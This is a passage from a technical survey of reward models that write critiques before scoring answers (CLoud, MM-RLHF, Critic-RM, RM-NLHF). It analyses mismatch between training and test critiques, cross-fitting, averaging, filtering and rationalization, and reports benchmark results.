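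With little training data, critiques can lower a reward model's accuracy even when the training and test critiques match, as they always do in the work of Ye and colleagues, who trained on 5,000 preference pairs. For a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 base model, critiques by the chat version of the same model lowered accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category from 54.5% to 43.1%, and on safety from 60.0% to 38.8%. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised reasoning accuracy to 75.0%. A reward model built on Command R, which had already been through a lot of preference training, reached 90.3% in reasoning without critiques and at most 87.9% with them. These reward models trained for only 155 steps, and several scored below chance in the chat category, so they may not have had time to learn how much weight to give the critiques. Accuracy below the level without critiques is therefore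 a sign of mismatch between training and test critiques, but doesn't prove it.

The larger weakness of the CLoud comparison is that its two arms differ in their critics as well as in the critiques their heads were trained on. The joint loss trains the critic to reproduce its own samples in the on-policy arm, and trains it further on a much stronger model's critiques in the off-policy arm. The two arms therefore write different critiques at test time, so the right-hand column of the grid compares critics as well as heads.

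It is unclear which way the extra training on the stronger model's critiques biases the result. It could improve the off-policy critic, in which case the experiment would understate the harm from mismatch. But the critic has already trained on those critiques once, and another pass could lead it to memorise them. Learning difficult text may also change the shared trunk in ways that make it less useful to the scoring head, whereas training on a model's own samples changes the trunk little. Ankner and colleagues also describe a search for training settings for conventional and CLoud models but mention none specifically for the off-policy arm, which adds to the uncertainty.

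The smaller model lost more, which is consistent with mismatch, since its critiques presumably resemble those of a 405-billion-parameter model less closely than the larger model's do. It may also have lost more because it is worse at judging answers directly and so depends more on the critiques.

Ankner and colleagues give a chat example in which the head seems to give little weight to praise. A user asks what "perfect information" means in the strategy game *Into the Breach*. The rejected answer defines it as all players having access to the same information at the same time, which is wrong, since players could all be equally ignorant of something. The 8-billion-parameter model's critiques call both explanations "clear and concise" and both definitions accurate, yet the head scores the preferred answer 0.0170 and the rejected one −0.0215. The difference comes either from the answers themselves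 or from the rest of the critiques, which describe the rejected answer as padded. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap means a 51% chance that a judge prefers the better answer. So small a gap is consistent with the head having learned that this critic's praise is unreliable, but a single pass over the data at a low learning rate could also explain it.

### Human critiques at test time in MM-RLHF

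Zhang and colleagues, who chose teacher forcing, filled the top row instead. They tested their head on the model's own critiques and then on human ones, using 170 pairs of answers from their own dataset, and compared it with a reward model that had no critiques at all. The share of pairs in the right order was:

| Kind of prompt | No critiques | Own critiques | Human critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
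| Multiple choice | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Long answers | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short answers | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Video | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The model scores 10 points higher with critiques than without them, despite teacher forcing. So a head trained only on reference critiques can still gain from the model's own critiques. The 70-billion-parameter off-policy model also gained from them on RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues did not train a head on the model's own critiques, so we don't know how much more that would have helped.

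The gap between 0.85 and 0.93 includes the effects of both mismatch and poor critiques. It amounts to about 14 pairs, which aren't all independent evidence because many pairs share a prompt. Most of the gap comes from short answers, where accuracy was lower with the model's own critiques than with none. For long answers and video, accuracy was the same with the model's critiques as with human ones, so there was no loss for either problem to explain. The quality of the training text also mattered. When the critic learned from the annotators' brief notes without GPT-4o's additions, overall accuracy with its own critiques was 0.79.

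In the safety category, accuracy was 0.69 both with human critiques and with no critiques. Neither of the two problems can explain that, because the head had trained on human critiques and the people who wrote the test critiques had also ranked the answers. The head may never have learned to use safety critiques, since only about one in fifteen prompts in the dataset were about safety. The annotators may also have described problems common to both answers and said little about which was worse. The test had so few safety prompts that a couple of unusual ones could also produce this result.

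### Critiques that give away the label

The 0.93 probably overstates what a better critic could achieve. The annotators wrote their critiques to justify rankings they had already made, so a critique can state where an answer ranked as well as why. If a critique says that an answer is the worst of the set, the head can score it from that statement alone. A critic that is given only the answer, without the ranking, can't supply this information.

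This effect can be very strong in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *e-SNLI* (2018), people wrote explanations for the labels in a large dataset. A classifier given only the explanation recovered the label 96.83% of the time. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also notes that one can easily detect which label an explanation was written for.

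A later experiment closely resembles the top row of the grid. *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) reports that models that learned from a few explained examples always did worse than models that learned from labels alone. Accuracy rose drastically when the models received human explanations at test time. The paper's interpretation is that human explanations contain clues to the label that generated ones miss. The generated explanations also mentioned people and places that appeared nowhere in the input, so poor critiques can explain a drop like this even without mismatch.

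Looking for label words is a weak test for such clues. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found a word for the label, such as "addiction", in 5.6% of explanations for the expert-annotated test data and 8% of those for the novice-annotated data. But in the inference experiment, the phrase "we do not know" was a good indicator of the label without naming it. A better test is to train a classifier on the critiques alone, as was done for e-SNLI, and compare its accuracy with what a careful reader could achieve from the answer.

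Leakage raises scores in the left-hand column of the grid, where the head is tested on reference critiques. In the right-hand column, it worsens the mismatch for a head that trained on reference critiques. If leakage made reference critiques right 99% of the time about both flawed and sound answers, the odds behind a single flag would rise from 931:1 to 9,801:1, and almost nothing in the answers could outweigh the flag.

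The reference critiques that Ankner and colleagues used carry less of this risk, since the larger model wrote them without seeing the label.

### Which cells the studies fill

None of the four main studies fills the whole grid:

| | Trained and tested on reference | Trained on reference, tested on own | Trained on own, tested on reference | Trained and tested on own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankner and colleagues | – | yes | – | yes |
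| Zhang and colleagues | yes | yes | – | – |
| Ye and colleagues | yes, with outside models | – | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues | – | – | – | yes |

Combining different rows of this table into a complete grid would be a mistake because the studies use different models, data and tests. Their reference critiques also differ in kind, since some come from GPT-4o building on a human note and others from a language model working alone.

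Yu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison across methods, because they trained several kinds of reward model on the same preference data, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On RewardBench, a conventional reward model scored 86.4%. Their version of Ye and colleagues' method, which uses another model's critiques in both training and use, scored 87.3%, and their version of CLoud scored 87.6%. For each of these two models, the critiques in training and use came from the same source, and which source it was made little difference. Yu and colleagues' own method, which filters and refines the self-generated critiques before training, scored between 89.6% and 90.5%.

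CLoud outperformed a conventional model by only 1.2 points in Yu and colleagues' comparison, whereas Ankner and colleagues found a 5.84-point advantage at the same size. Ankner and colleagues started from a base model, while Yu and colleagues used one that had already been instruction-tuned. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that critiques helped weaker starting models most. If a strong starting model gains less from critiques, it may also lose less from a mismatch in them, so the 5.60 points should not be taken as a general estimate.

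Adding the two missing conditions to the CLoud experiment would take little compute. The 405-billion-parameter model would write about 6,000 critiques, one for each answer in RewardBench, and both existing sets of reward models could then score the answers using those critiques. Their accuracy would show whether the off-policy head scores well when given the kind of critiques it trained on, and how well the on-policy head scores when given better critiques than those it trained on.

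A clean version would also hold the critic fixed, so that both heads read the same text at test time. That requires keeping the critic's weights separate from those that the reward loss changes. Li and colleagues built a suitable training system for another purpose. It includes a verifier, which checks a reward model's critiques against a list of points that a good critique should cover. The reward model and the verifier are separate adapters, small sets of added weights, on top of one shared, frozen model. Li and colleagues trained the verifier on critiques sampled from the initial reward model so that its inputs would match those it would see later, which is the same reasoning as CLoud's. With a similar setup, a developer could train two heads on different critiques without changing the critic.

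A control with random critiques, taken from unrelated answers, would be worth adding. *Beyond Surface Alignment* includes one. Human explanations at test time gave the best results, followed by model-written ones and then random ones, so the models were using the content of the explanations. If a similar control on the safety prompts in MM-RLHF also gave 0.69, the head was probably not using the critiques there.

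### Averaging over several critiques

Averaging the scores from several critiques can improve a reward model without retraining. It reduces errors that vary between critiques but not errors they all share, so it also gives a rough idea of how much of a critic's error is systematic.

The flag example could describe two different critics. Each time the first writes a critique, it has a 60% chance of flagging a flawed answer and a 15% chance of flagging a sound one. The second always flags the same 60% of flawed answers and the same 15% of sound ones. With one critique per answer, both put 72.5% of mixed pairs in the right order, counting ties as half right. The second critic would stay at 72.5% however many critiques it wrote, but with 16 per answer the first would get more than 99% right, because flawed answers would collect about ten flags on average and sound ones two or three.

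Measured gains are much closer to the second case. Ankner and colleagues averaged up to 16 critiques and improved results in one RewardBench category, reasoning, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Best-of-N selection on ArenaHard did not improve. They also sorted the reasoning problems by the average number of sentences in the two answers, as a proxy for the number of reasoning steps. For the smaller model, accuracy rose steadily only on problems whose answers averaged one or two sentences, and on longer ones it fell once the number of critiques passed eight. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which keeps the critiques fairly similar, so some errors that seem constant across critiques might vary at a higher temperature.

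Yu and colleagues used a higher temperature (0.95) and 32 critiques, and found somewhat larger gains. On RewardBench, their version of CLoud rose from 87.6% to 88.5%, and the two variants of their own method rose from 89.6% to 90.5% and from 90.5% to 91.0%. CLoud's improvement came from safety (2.5 points) and reasoning (1.7 points), while its chat-hard score fell slightly. Even so, using 32 critiques removed less than a tenth of CLoud's errors.

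Zhang and colleagues found that averaging over several critiques lowered accuracy. They attribute this to sampling, which occasionally produces an inaccurate critique, and say that a critic trained on human annotations is already accurate enough without extra samples. This explanation is incomplete, because a single critique can also be inaccurate, and averaging normally reduces the effect of a bad one. It makes more sense if their single critique was the model's most probable one, which may be more reliable than a random sample.

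Teacher forcing could also have contributed. In the flag example, one mistaken flag among eight critiques shifts the average score by 0.85 if the head was trained on reference critiques, and by 0.27 if it was trained on the model's own. A shift of 0.85 is large enough to reverse the order of two answers whose scores would otherwise differ modestly. The reward models that gained from averaging all had heads trained on self-generated critiques, and the one that lost did not. But the models also differ in the kind of data, the size of the test and the sampling temperature, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Averaging critiques for both the off-policy and on-policy CLoud models would directly test whether teacher forcing matters.

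## Why one round of self-generated critiques leaves a mismatch

The CLoud recipe of Ankner and colleagues replaces the reference critiques with the model's own only once. Some mismatch between training and use remains, because the critic was already trained on reference critiques of the same answers, and joint training then changes the critic. The answers also change if another language model is trained against the scores.

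### Critiques of answers the critic has already studied

The critic generates the head's training critiques for the same answers it was just trained to critique, so it partly reproduces the reference critiques from memory. If a reference critique pointed out a sign error, the critic may point it out again, even if it would miss the same kind of error in a new answer. The head therefore trains on more accurate critiques than it will receive in use, and learns to rely on them too much. If the critic had memorised every reference critique word for word, the head would train on the reference critiques themselves, as it does with teacher forcing.

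In the flag example, the critic flags 60% of flawed answers and 15% of sound ones. Suppose these rates hold for new answers, but the critic flags 80% and 8% of the answers it was trained on. A head trained on those same answers then has a log loss of 0.64 nats on new ones, versus 0.58 for a matched head and 0.92 for a head trained on reference critiques. With these invented numbers, one round removes about five sixths of the mismatch, but the head still puts the odds that a lone flag is right at 46 to 1, when the true odds are 8.5 to 1.

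In CLoud, a remembered critique could also reveal the label, because it partly reflects the opinion of the model that chose the preferred answers.

The same problem arises in stacking, where a second model learns from the outputs of a first. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, noted that a look-up table can reproduce its training data perfectly, so a model's outputs on its training data can reveal very little about its errors on other data. Wolpert's solution was to hide part of the data from the first model. One illustration uses five examples, each with three numbers and their sum. The first-level models train on four examples and predict the sum for the fifth, and this repeats until each example has been left out once. The second-level model learns from the five sets of predictions, paired with the true sums. Before use, the first-level models train again on all five examples.

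Statisticians use a similar procedure when one estimate depends on another. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) named it cross-fitting. In a simulation in that paper, overfitting substantially biased the final estimate until the sample was split. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains that if a first-step model is fitted without part of the data, its errors are independent of the observations in that part.

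With 10,000 preference pairs and five parts, cross-fitting a critic would go as follows:

1. Split the pairs into five parts of 2,000, keeping pairs with the same prompt together.
2. Fine-tune a critic on the reference critiques in parts 2 to 5, and have it critique the answers in part 1.
3. Repeat this for the other four parts, starting from the original language model each time.
4. Fine-tune a final critic on all the reference critiques, for actual use.
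5. Add the reward head and train it on all 10,000 pairs, using the critiques from steps 2 and 3.

Each of the five temporary critics trains on four fifths of the data, so together they take as much compute as four extra fine-tuning runs. The number of critiques to generate stays the same. The temporary critics get slightly less training than the final one, so the head may learn to give critiques slightly too little weight.

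A shared trunk weakens this remedy. *Stacked Sequential Learning* (Cohen and Carvalho, 2005) describes stacking as a "firewall" between the two models. In CLoud, however, the head reads the internal state of a trunk trained on the reference critiques of all 10,000 pairs. Even if a temporary critic writes the critique, that state may still contain information from the reference critique.

For cases where data is plentiful, Cohen and Carvalho also suggest training the first model on one half of the data and the second model on the other, which takes less computation. This would suit reward models well, because the head needs preference labels but no reference critiques. A developer can collect reference critiques for one set of prompts and train the head on a different set, which also avoids the problem with the trunk.

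Their experiments on finding signature lines in emails show how much a mismatch of this general kind can matter. One model was trained with the true label of the previous line but had to use its own prediction of that label in testing. It got 31.83% of lines wrong, while a model that ignored neighbouring lines got 3.47% wrong. After one false alarm, the first model often marked every remaining line as part of the signature. Training on held-out predictions, with the data split into five parts, reduced the error to 2.63%. However, these experiments compare held-out predictions with true labels, which correspond to teacher forcing, so they don't measure how much mismatch remains after one round of self-generated critiques.

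*How (not) to train a dependency parser* (Agić and Schluter, 2017) tested cross-fitting on parsers, programs that analyse grammar using word classes supplied by a tagger. Across 26 languages, parsers trained on hand-annotated tags attached an average of 79.7% of words correctly, compared with 80.8% for parsers trained on held-out tagger output. When a much weaker tagger supplied the tags at test time, ordinary cross-fitting raised accuracy from 60.6% to 64.7%, but training on that tagger's own output raised it to 75.4%. The weak tagger had learned from other texts, so it had not already seen the correct tags for the parser's training sentences. A reward model has the same setup when its head trains on prompts that the critic was not trained on.

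### Joint training changes the critic

The critic wrote the critiques in the CLoud dataset before joint training. The reward loss then changed the shared trunk, so the critic that writes critiques in use differs from the one that wrote the dataset.

The language-modelling term in the joint loss limits this change. Call the critic p_old before joint training and p_new afterwards. Averaged over many sampled critiques, the term equals

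language-modelling loss = H(p_old) + KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

H(p_old), the entropy of the old critic's critiques, is constant. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the old and new critics give to the old critic's text. It is zero when the critic has not changed, so the term pulls the critic back towards its starting point. The term can't hold the critic exactly there, because the reward loss pulls the trunk elsewhere. With only one sampled critique per answer, the critic can also drift by memorising those samples.

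Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2). A drift of 0.01 nats per critique is 0.02 nats for a pair, so the distance is at most 0.1, and the share of pairs that the head ranks wrongly can rise by at most 10 percentage points. Over a 300-token critique, 0.01 nats is about 0.00003 nats per token, which is too little to notice in a training curve. The actual harm is probably much smaller than the bound, since many changes in wording don't affect the score. A developer can measure the drift by having the old critic write critiques of held-out answers and comparing their log-probabilities under the old and new critics.

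Separate adapters on a frozen trunk, like those that Li and colleagues use, prevent the reward loss from changing the critic. The scoring adapter must then read the prompt, answer and critique again, because the internal states saved during writing were computed with the critic's adapter. This takes some extra compute, but reading a text is much faster than generating it token by token.

The developer can also keep the joint training and add a final step. In this step, the developer freezes the trunk and the language-modelling head, has the finished critic write new critiques for pairs it has not trained on, and retrains only the reward head. Retraining the reward head alone does not change how the model writes critiques. Repeating the whole joint stage instead would change the trunk again and leave another mismatch, though perhaps a smaller one.

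### A policy trained on the scores writes new answers

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the language model that learns from the reward model's scores. As the policy's answers become less like those in the preference data, the critic has to assess unfamiliar answers, and the head has to score both the answers and the critiques.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this as covariate shift in a model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Such a model has to trade accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others, and the best trade-off depends on which answers are common. A reward model fitted to the old answers is therefore generally not the best one for the new answers, even with unlimited training data.

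They correct for this by giving each old pair of answers, a and b, a weight in the reward loss:

w = [π_new(a) × π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)]

π_old and π_new are the probabilities of an answer under the policy that wrote the data and under the current one. The probability of the label cancels out because it does not depend on who wrote the answers. If the reward model writes critiques and its critic has not changed, the probability of each critique given its answer cancels too. The old critiques can then stay, and the method needs no new labels.

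The weights can become extreme. If the new policy makes every token of a 300-token answer 2% more likely, that answer's weight is about 380, and a pair of such answers has a weight of about 145,000. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight. One remedy they describe is to raise the weights to a power below 1, which makes training more stable but introduces some bias. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so they retrain it only every k updates. In experiments on summarisation and chat, this approach did significantly better than standard methods.

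Collecting fresh preferences avoids extreme weights but costs more. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) says that collecting them repeatedly from human annotators is often intractable, and instead adapts the reward model to the policy's current answers throughout training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses simulated choices and alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. Earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches, and preventing this required changing the policy's update rule. An up-to-date reward model may therefore not be enough to keep training stable.

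A frozen reward model sometimes works well. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four other models, then used it without further updates to train Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 samples per run, the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's accuracy. But the problems had answer keys, and such problems may give a policy fewer ways to gain undeserved reward than open-ended writing does, so the result may not carry over to chat.

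### MetaRM, a scorer for a changing critic

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* provides the best direct measurement of a scorer falling behind a changing critic. It presents a training method called RM-NLHF, in which a critic compares two answers in writing and names the better one. The method trains the critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends partly on the quality of the critique, because a correct verdict often comes with an unsound critique.

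Some of the training pairs have human critiques. For these, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini extracts the core arguments from the human's critique and the critic's, and scores how well they agree. A wrong verdict gets a reward of 0, and a right one gets 1, plus a bonus λ if the agreement score is above 0.5. Output in an invalid format gets −1.

MetaRM predicts this reward for the pairs without human critiques. It is the same language model as the critic, but with a final layer that outputs a single number. Its input is the prompt, both answers and the critic's critique, and it is trained to minimise the squared error between its prediction and the reward calculated from the human critique. When MetaRM is in use, a right verdict earns 1 plus the predicted bonus, which is limited to between 0 and λ, and a wrong verdict still earns 0.

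Before reinforcement learning starts, MetaRM trains on eight critiques per prompt from the untrained critic. After that, each step has a fixed order:

1. The critic writes new critiques for all the pairs in the batch.
2. GPT-5 mini compares the critiques with human ones where these exist.
3. MetaRM trains on the resulting rewards.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the remaining critiques.
5. The critic trains on both sets of rewards.

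MetaRM has therefore always trained on critiques from the current critic before it scores any. Unlike a reward head, it grades critiques rather than answers, but it is just as vulnerable to changes in how the critic writes.

The researchers tracked MetaRM's accuracy on held-out pairs by measuring how often it agreed with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which this time did the comparison to human critiques. A frozen MetaRM started out about as accurate as the updated one but gradually got worse as the critic trained, while the updated one stayed accurate.

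The effect on the finished critic was smaller. The ablation used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and varied only the reward for pairs without human critiques. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Reward for pairs without human critiques | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 0.5214 | 0.5757 |
| Verdict only | 0.5347 | 0.6168 |
| Verdict and frozen MetaRM | 0.5493 | 0.6273 |
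| Verdict and updated MetaRM | 0.5552 | 0.6356 |
| Updated MetaRM only | 0.5579 | 0.6143 |
| Updated MetaRM, output rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.5469 | – |
| Updated MetaRM as a classifier | 0.5400 | – |
| MetaRM with faster updates | 0.5407 | – |

Updating MetaRM raised the average benchmark score by 0.0059 for Qwen-7B and 0.0083 for Llama-8B. The frozen version had already provided 71% and 56% of the total gain over verdict-only rewards. For each model, updating helped on five of the seven benchmarks, but a single benchmark accounted for at least two thirds of the average improvement. Without RewardBench 2, the gain for Llama-8B would be 0.0024. The accuracy curves make it plausible that updating helps, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

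Updating the MetaRM faster gave a worse result than not updating it at all. With twice the learning rate and two passes over each batch, Qwen-7B scored 0.5407, compared with 0.5493 when the MetaRM was frozen. A MetaRM that adapts too quickly can fit the latest batch and lose what it learned from earlier ones.

The "verdict only" row is the variant that used human-critique rewards on only part of the data. The main text calls this combination "catastrophic", says it did worse than rewarding verdicts alone on all the data, and attributes this to conflicting reward signals. In the ablation, however, the variant beat the untrained model by 0.0133 for Qwen-7B and 0.0411 for Llama-8B. These results are compatible, since training can help and still help less than a simpler reward would, but "catastrophic" seems too strong. The explanation is also incomplete, because the training method compares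 each critique only with others for the same prompt, which cancels out a generally higher level of reward on some prompts.

Li and colleagues ran a similar variant on Gemma3-12B, with human critiques for a fifth of the pairs. When they applied their critique-quality reward and guidance only to those pairs, the average score was 67.4%, almost the same as when they rewarded verdicts alone. They also trained RM-NLHF itself, which had no clear advantage over verdict-only training even with an updated MetaRM. It scored 66.25% against 65.93% on Qwen3-4B, and 67.21% against 67.44% on Gemma3-12B.

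The original paper reports a bigger advantage in its full-scale experiment, but it compares RM-NLHF's average on six benchmarks (0.6481) with an average on seven for the version without any reward for critique quality (0.6158). On all seven, RM-NLHF scores 0.6344, which cuts the advantage from 0.032 to 0.019. In another ablation, MetaRM also trained on pairs without human critiques, with targets that depended only on the verdict. That version scored 0.6332, close to the corrected 0.6344, so the extra training made hardly any difference.

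Li and colleagues found a much larger benefit from updating their rubric generator, which writes the list of points the verifier uses. Freezing it reduced the average from 70.3% to 66.7%. But the rubric generator reads only the prompt and the answers, so changes in the critic's writing can't make its inputs unfamiliar. More likely, it needed the extra training to write good rubrics for pairs without human critiques. The verifier does read critiques, and they kept it frozen throughout. Its task is easier than MetaRM's because it works from the rubric, and it was accurate even with few human critiques to learn from.

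### What another round costs

RM-NLHF's whole procedure increased the time per training step from 156 to 196 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 655 to 766 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter one. Updating MetaRM and scoring with it took 41 of the 196 seconds and 197 of the 766. A frozen MetaRM would still have to do the scoring, so updating alone takes less time than that. The comparisons with human critiques ran while the critic was writing, which avoided most of the delay they would have added but not the fees for GPT-5 mini.

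For a reward model like CLoud, another round requires one new critique of each answer and some training of the head. The preference labels remain valid, so the same answers need no new annotation. If the reward model will only select among answers from a fixed language model, one more round after the critic is final should be enough, preferably on prompts the critic was not trained on. If a policy is trained against the scores, the round has to be repeated as the policy's answers change, and reliable new labels become the main expense.

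A small test can show whether a refresh is worthwhile. The developer has the current critic write critiques of some recent labelled pairs, then retrains a copy of the head on half of the pairs. If the copy's log loss on the other half is no lower than the old head's, there is probably little mismatch to remove. If it is lower, multiplying all the old head's scores by one constant may be enough to correct its overconfidence. In the flag example, a factor of 0.56 reduces the odds implied by a lone flag from 46:1 to the correct 8.5:1. Rescaling doesn't change any rankings, though, so a head that gives flags too much weight relative to evidence in the answers still has to be retrained.

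## What the critic learns from its own critiques

Refreshing the critiques keeps the reward head matched to the critic, but a better-matched head doesn't make the critiques any better. Whether they improve depends on what the critic learns from its own text. Imitation and reinforcement learning both change the critic in roughly this way:

update = average over sampled critiques c of w(c) × ∇ log p(c)

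Here p(c) is the probability the critic gives to critique c, and ∇ log p(c) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make c more likely. The developer chooses the weight w(c). CLoud gives every critique the same weight. A developer can instead give weight only to critiques that reach the right verdict, or use reinforcement learning, where the weight can be negative.

### Imitating every critique

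With equal weights, the average update is zero. Each critique turns up with probability p(c), and ∇ log p(c) equals ∇p(c) / p(c), so the probabilities cancel:

Σ p(c) ∇ log p(c) = Σ ∇p(c) = ∇ Σ p(c) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible critiques add up to 1 whatever the critic's parameters are, so making one critique more likely makes others less likely. When the critic imitates its own critiques in the same proportions as it already writes them, these changes cancel out.

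Suppose the critic flags a certain sign error 60% of the time, and a single parameter, the log-odds of a flag, sets that rate. Training on a critique that flags the error pushes the parameter up by 0.4, and training on one that doesn't pushes it down by 0.6. The average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. For an error that the critic flags only 2% of the time, the pushes are 0.98 up and 0.02 down, which also average to zero, so the critic goes on missing that error 98% of the time.

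This agrees with the earlier formula, in which the language-modelling loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the old critic. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when joint training starts, so the gradient of the loss is zero there. Once the reward loss has changed the trunk, the language-modelling term pulls the critic back towards its old skills and blind spots.

In a finite dataset the cancellation is only approximate. Among 1,000 critiques of answers with the sign error, the share that flag it will typically differ from the critic's underlying flagging rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The critic's rate may drift by that much, with equal chances of moving up or down.

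The reward loss doesn't give the critic credit for its choice of words. CLoud computes this loss on fixed text, but generating fresh critiques at every step wouldn't help, because a small change in the parameters alters the probability of a word and not the word already drawn. To give the critic that credit, the developer has to multiply the gradient of the critique's log-probability, ∇ log p(c), by a reward, which is reinforcement learning.

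All this assumes sampling at temperature 1, which reproduces the critic's own probabilities. For a choice between two words, a temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60% chance of a flag becomes 69% and a 40% chance becomes 31%. A critic trained on these critiques makes its more likely choice even more often. After three rounds of sampling and training, the 40% chance would fall to 4%. Low temperatures therefore remove occasional mistakes, but they also make the critic even less likely to flag errors it usually misses.

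Ankner and colleagues probably avoided this. Their formula for sampling the training critiques has no temperature, while their formula for averaging several critiques in use includes one, set to 0.5. The guide to their code, *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models (CLoud)*, gives the commands for generating the training critiques but doesn't specify a temperature. If they did sample at temperature 1, there is a different, small mismatch. Their single-critique scores use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the head would have trained on more varied critiques than it receives in use.

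### Keeping critiques with the right verdict

Now suppose the developer keeps only critiques whose verdict agrees with the preference label. The weight is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the same cancellation gives

average update = ∇ P(right verdict)

Training then makes right verdicts more likely. It improves the reasons only so far as better reasons lead to right verdicts more often.

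Suppose 60% of critiques are sound and always reach the right verdict, while the other 40% guess between two answers. Half the guesses are right, so 80% of all critiques pass the filter, and a quarter of those are unsound, down from 40% originally. If the critic learns to reproduce the mix that passed, the unsound share falls to 14% after a second round and 8% after a third.

Filtering multiplies the odds that a critique is sound by the accuracy of sound critiques divided by the accuracy of unsound ones. If sound critiques are always right and unsound ones are right half the time, the ratio is 1 / 0.5, so the odds double each round. But if unsound critiques favour the longer answer, and the longer answer wins 90% of the time, one round only reduces their share from 40% to 37.5%. Their share can even grow, because careful checks and labels are sometimes wrong. If critiques that check the answers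 match the label only 85% of the time, the share that relies on length rises from 40% to 41%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which introduced RM-NLHF, says that unsound critiques pass in large part because there are only two possible verdicts. With ten equally tempting answers, a guess would pass one time in ten, and only 6% of passing critiques would be unsound. The paper found that models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

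### Critic-RM

Yu and colleagues call their filtering method Critic-RM. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct critiques each answer ten times and gives it a score each time. It samples at a temperature of 0.9, which changes its probabilities only slightly. The filter compares the average scores of the two answers in a pair, so it keeps or drops the pair together with all 20 critiques.

This is much weaker than filtering critiques one by one. If each pair of marks in the guessing example counts as one vote that is right 80% of the time, a majority of ten votes is right for 97% of pairs. Nearly everything therefore passes, and 39% of the votes that pass are still unsound.

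The pairs that the filter does drop are mostly ones where the critic consistently disagrees with the label. Some of these labels are wrong, and dropping those pairs helps. In other cases the critic has a blind spot, and dropping the pair removes the only evidence of its error.

The reward head trains on the surviving pairs, so it may learn to rely too heavily on the critic. In the flag example, the odds that a lone flag is right are 8.5 to 1. If the critic made the same mistakes every time, the filter would remove every pair in which a lone flag was wrong, and the head would learn that lone flags are always right. Critiques aren't filtered in use, so they would again differ from the ones the head trained on. A developer could avoid this by filtering only the critic's training data, then having the new critic write critiques for all the pairs, including those the filter dropped.

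After filtering, the same model refines the critiques. In one variant, it scores each critique from 1 to 10 and keeps the best two. In the other, it reads all ten critiques in varying order and writes summaries that keep the most common reasonable points. These steps can remove errors that appear in only a few critiques. But they add no outside information, and a summary of common points may leave out a flaw identified in only one of the ten critiques.

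Training takes two passes over the data. The first pass trains only critique writing. During the second, the weight on critique writing falls from 1 to 0.1, while the weight on scoring rises from 0 to 0.9. Keeping the weights constant gave worse results, as did training the scores first.

The critiques did get better. Yu and colleagues tested them on CriticBench, a collection of reasoning tasks. They measured how accurately the critiques judged answers, using an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. They also had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct use the critiques to correct the answers, and counted how many were right afterwards.

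| Source of critiques | Accuracy of critiques (F1) | Right after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, no further training | 80.8 | 67.0% |
| CLoud | 81.9 | 69.6% |
| Critic-RM with summaries | 88.3 | 74.3% |
| Critic-RM with ranking | 87.9 | 73.9% |

CLoud's critiques were hardly more accurate than the untrained model's, as one would expect from unfiltered imitation. Critic-RM gained about seven points, and the information behind that gain had to come from the labels. The labels were especially good for mathematics, where the preferred answer was one that reached the correct result.

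Commonsense questions were an exception. The F1 score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 65.5 to about 75, but the share of answers that were right after correction fell from 59.3% to 57.0% with summaries and 57.4% with ranking. This suggests the critiques became slightly less useful for fixing answers, though a drop this small could be due to chance.

The filter improved scores despite its drawbacks. Without it, accuracy on RewardBench was poor, especially on chat-hard prompts. Human preferences include many arbitrary or mistaken choices, so dropping the disputed pairs may remove more noise than information. About two thirds of the summary variant's lead over CLoud came from safety prompts, where it scored 94.5% and CLoud scored 89.0%. Both variants also beat CLoud on CrossEval, a benchmark outside the training data, scoring 73.0% and 74.7% against CLoud's 72.0%.

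### Critiques written with the label in view

If every critique of a pair reaches the wrong verdict, filtering leaves none to train on. The developer can instead tell the critic which answer won and ask it to explain why. This technique, called rationalization, comes from STaR, a 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues in which a language model learns from its own reasoning. When the model fails a problem, it receives the correct answer as a hint and generates reasoning that leads to it. The model is then trained to produce that reasoning without the hint.

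Rationalization can uncover real flaws. A critic that accepted −1 as a solution to the puzzle may find the sign error once it is told that the answer lost, because looking for a mistake that must be there is easier than deciding whether there is one. But it may also come up with a trivial reason, such as that the answer should have explained the quadratic formula. The 8-billion-parameter CLoud model produced this criticism for both answers to the puzzle. The sign-error critique and the trivial one would both agree with the label, so a filter on verdicts can't separate them.

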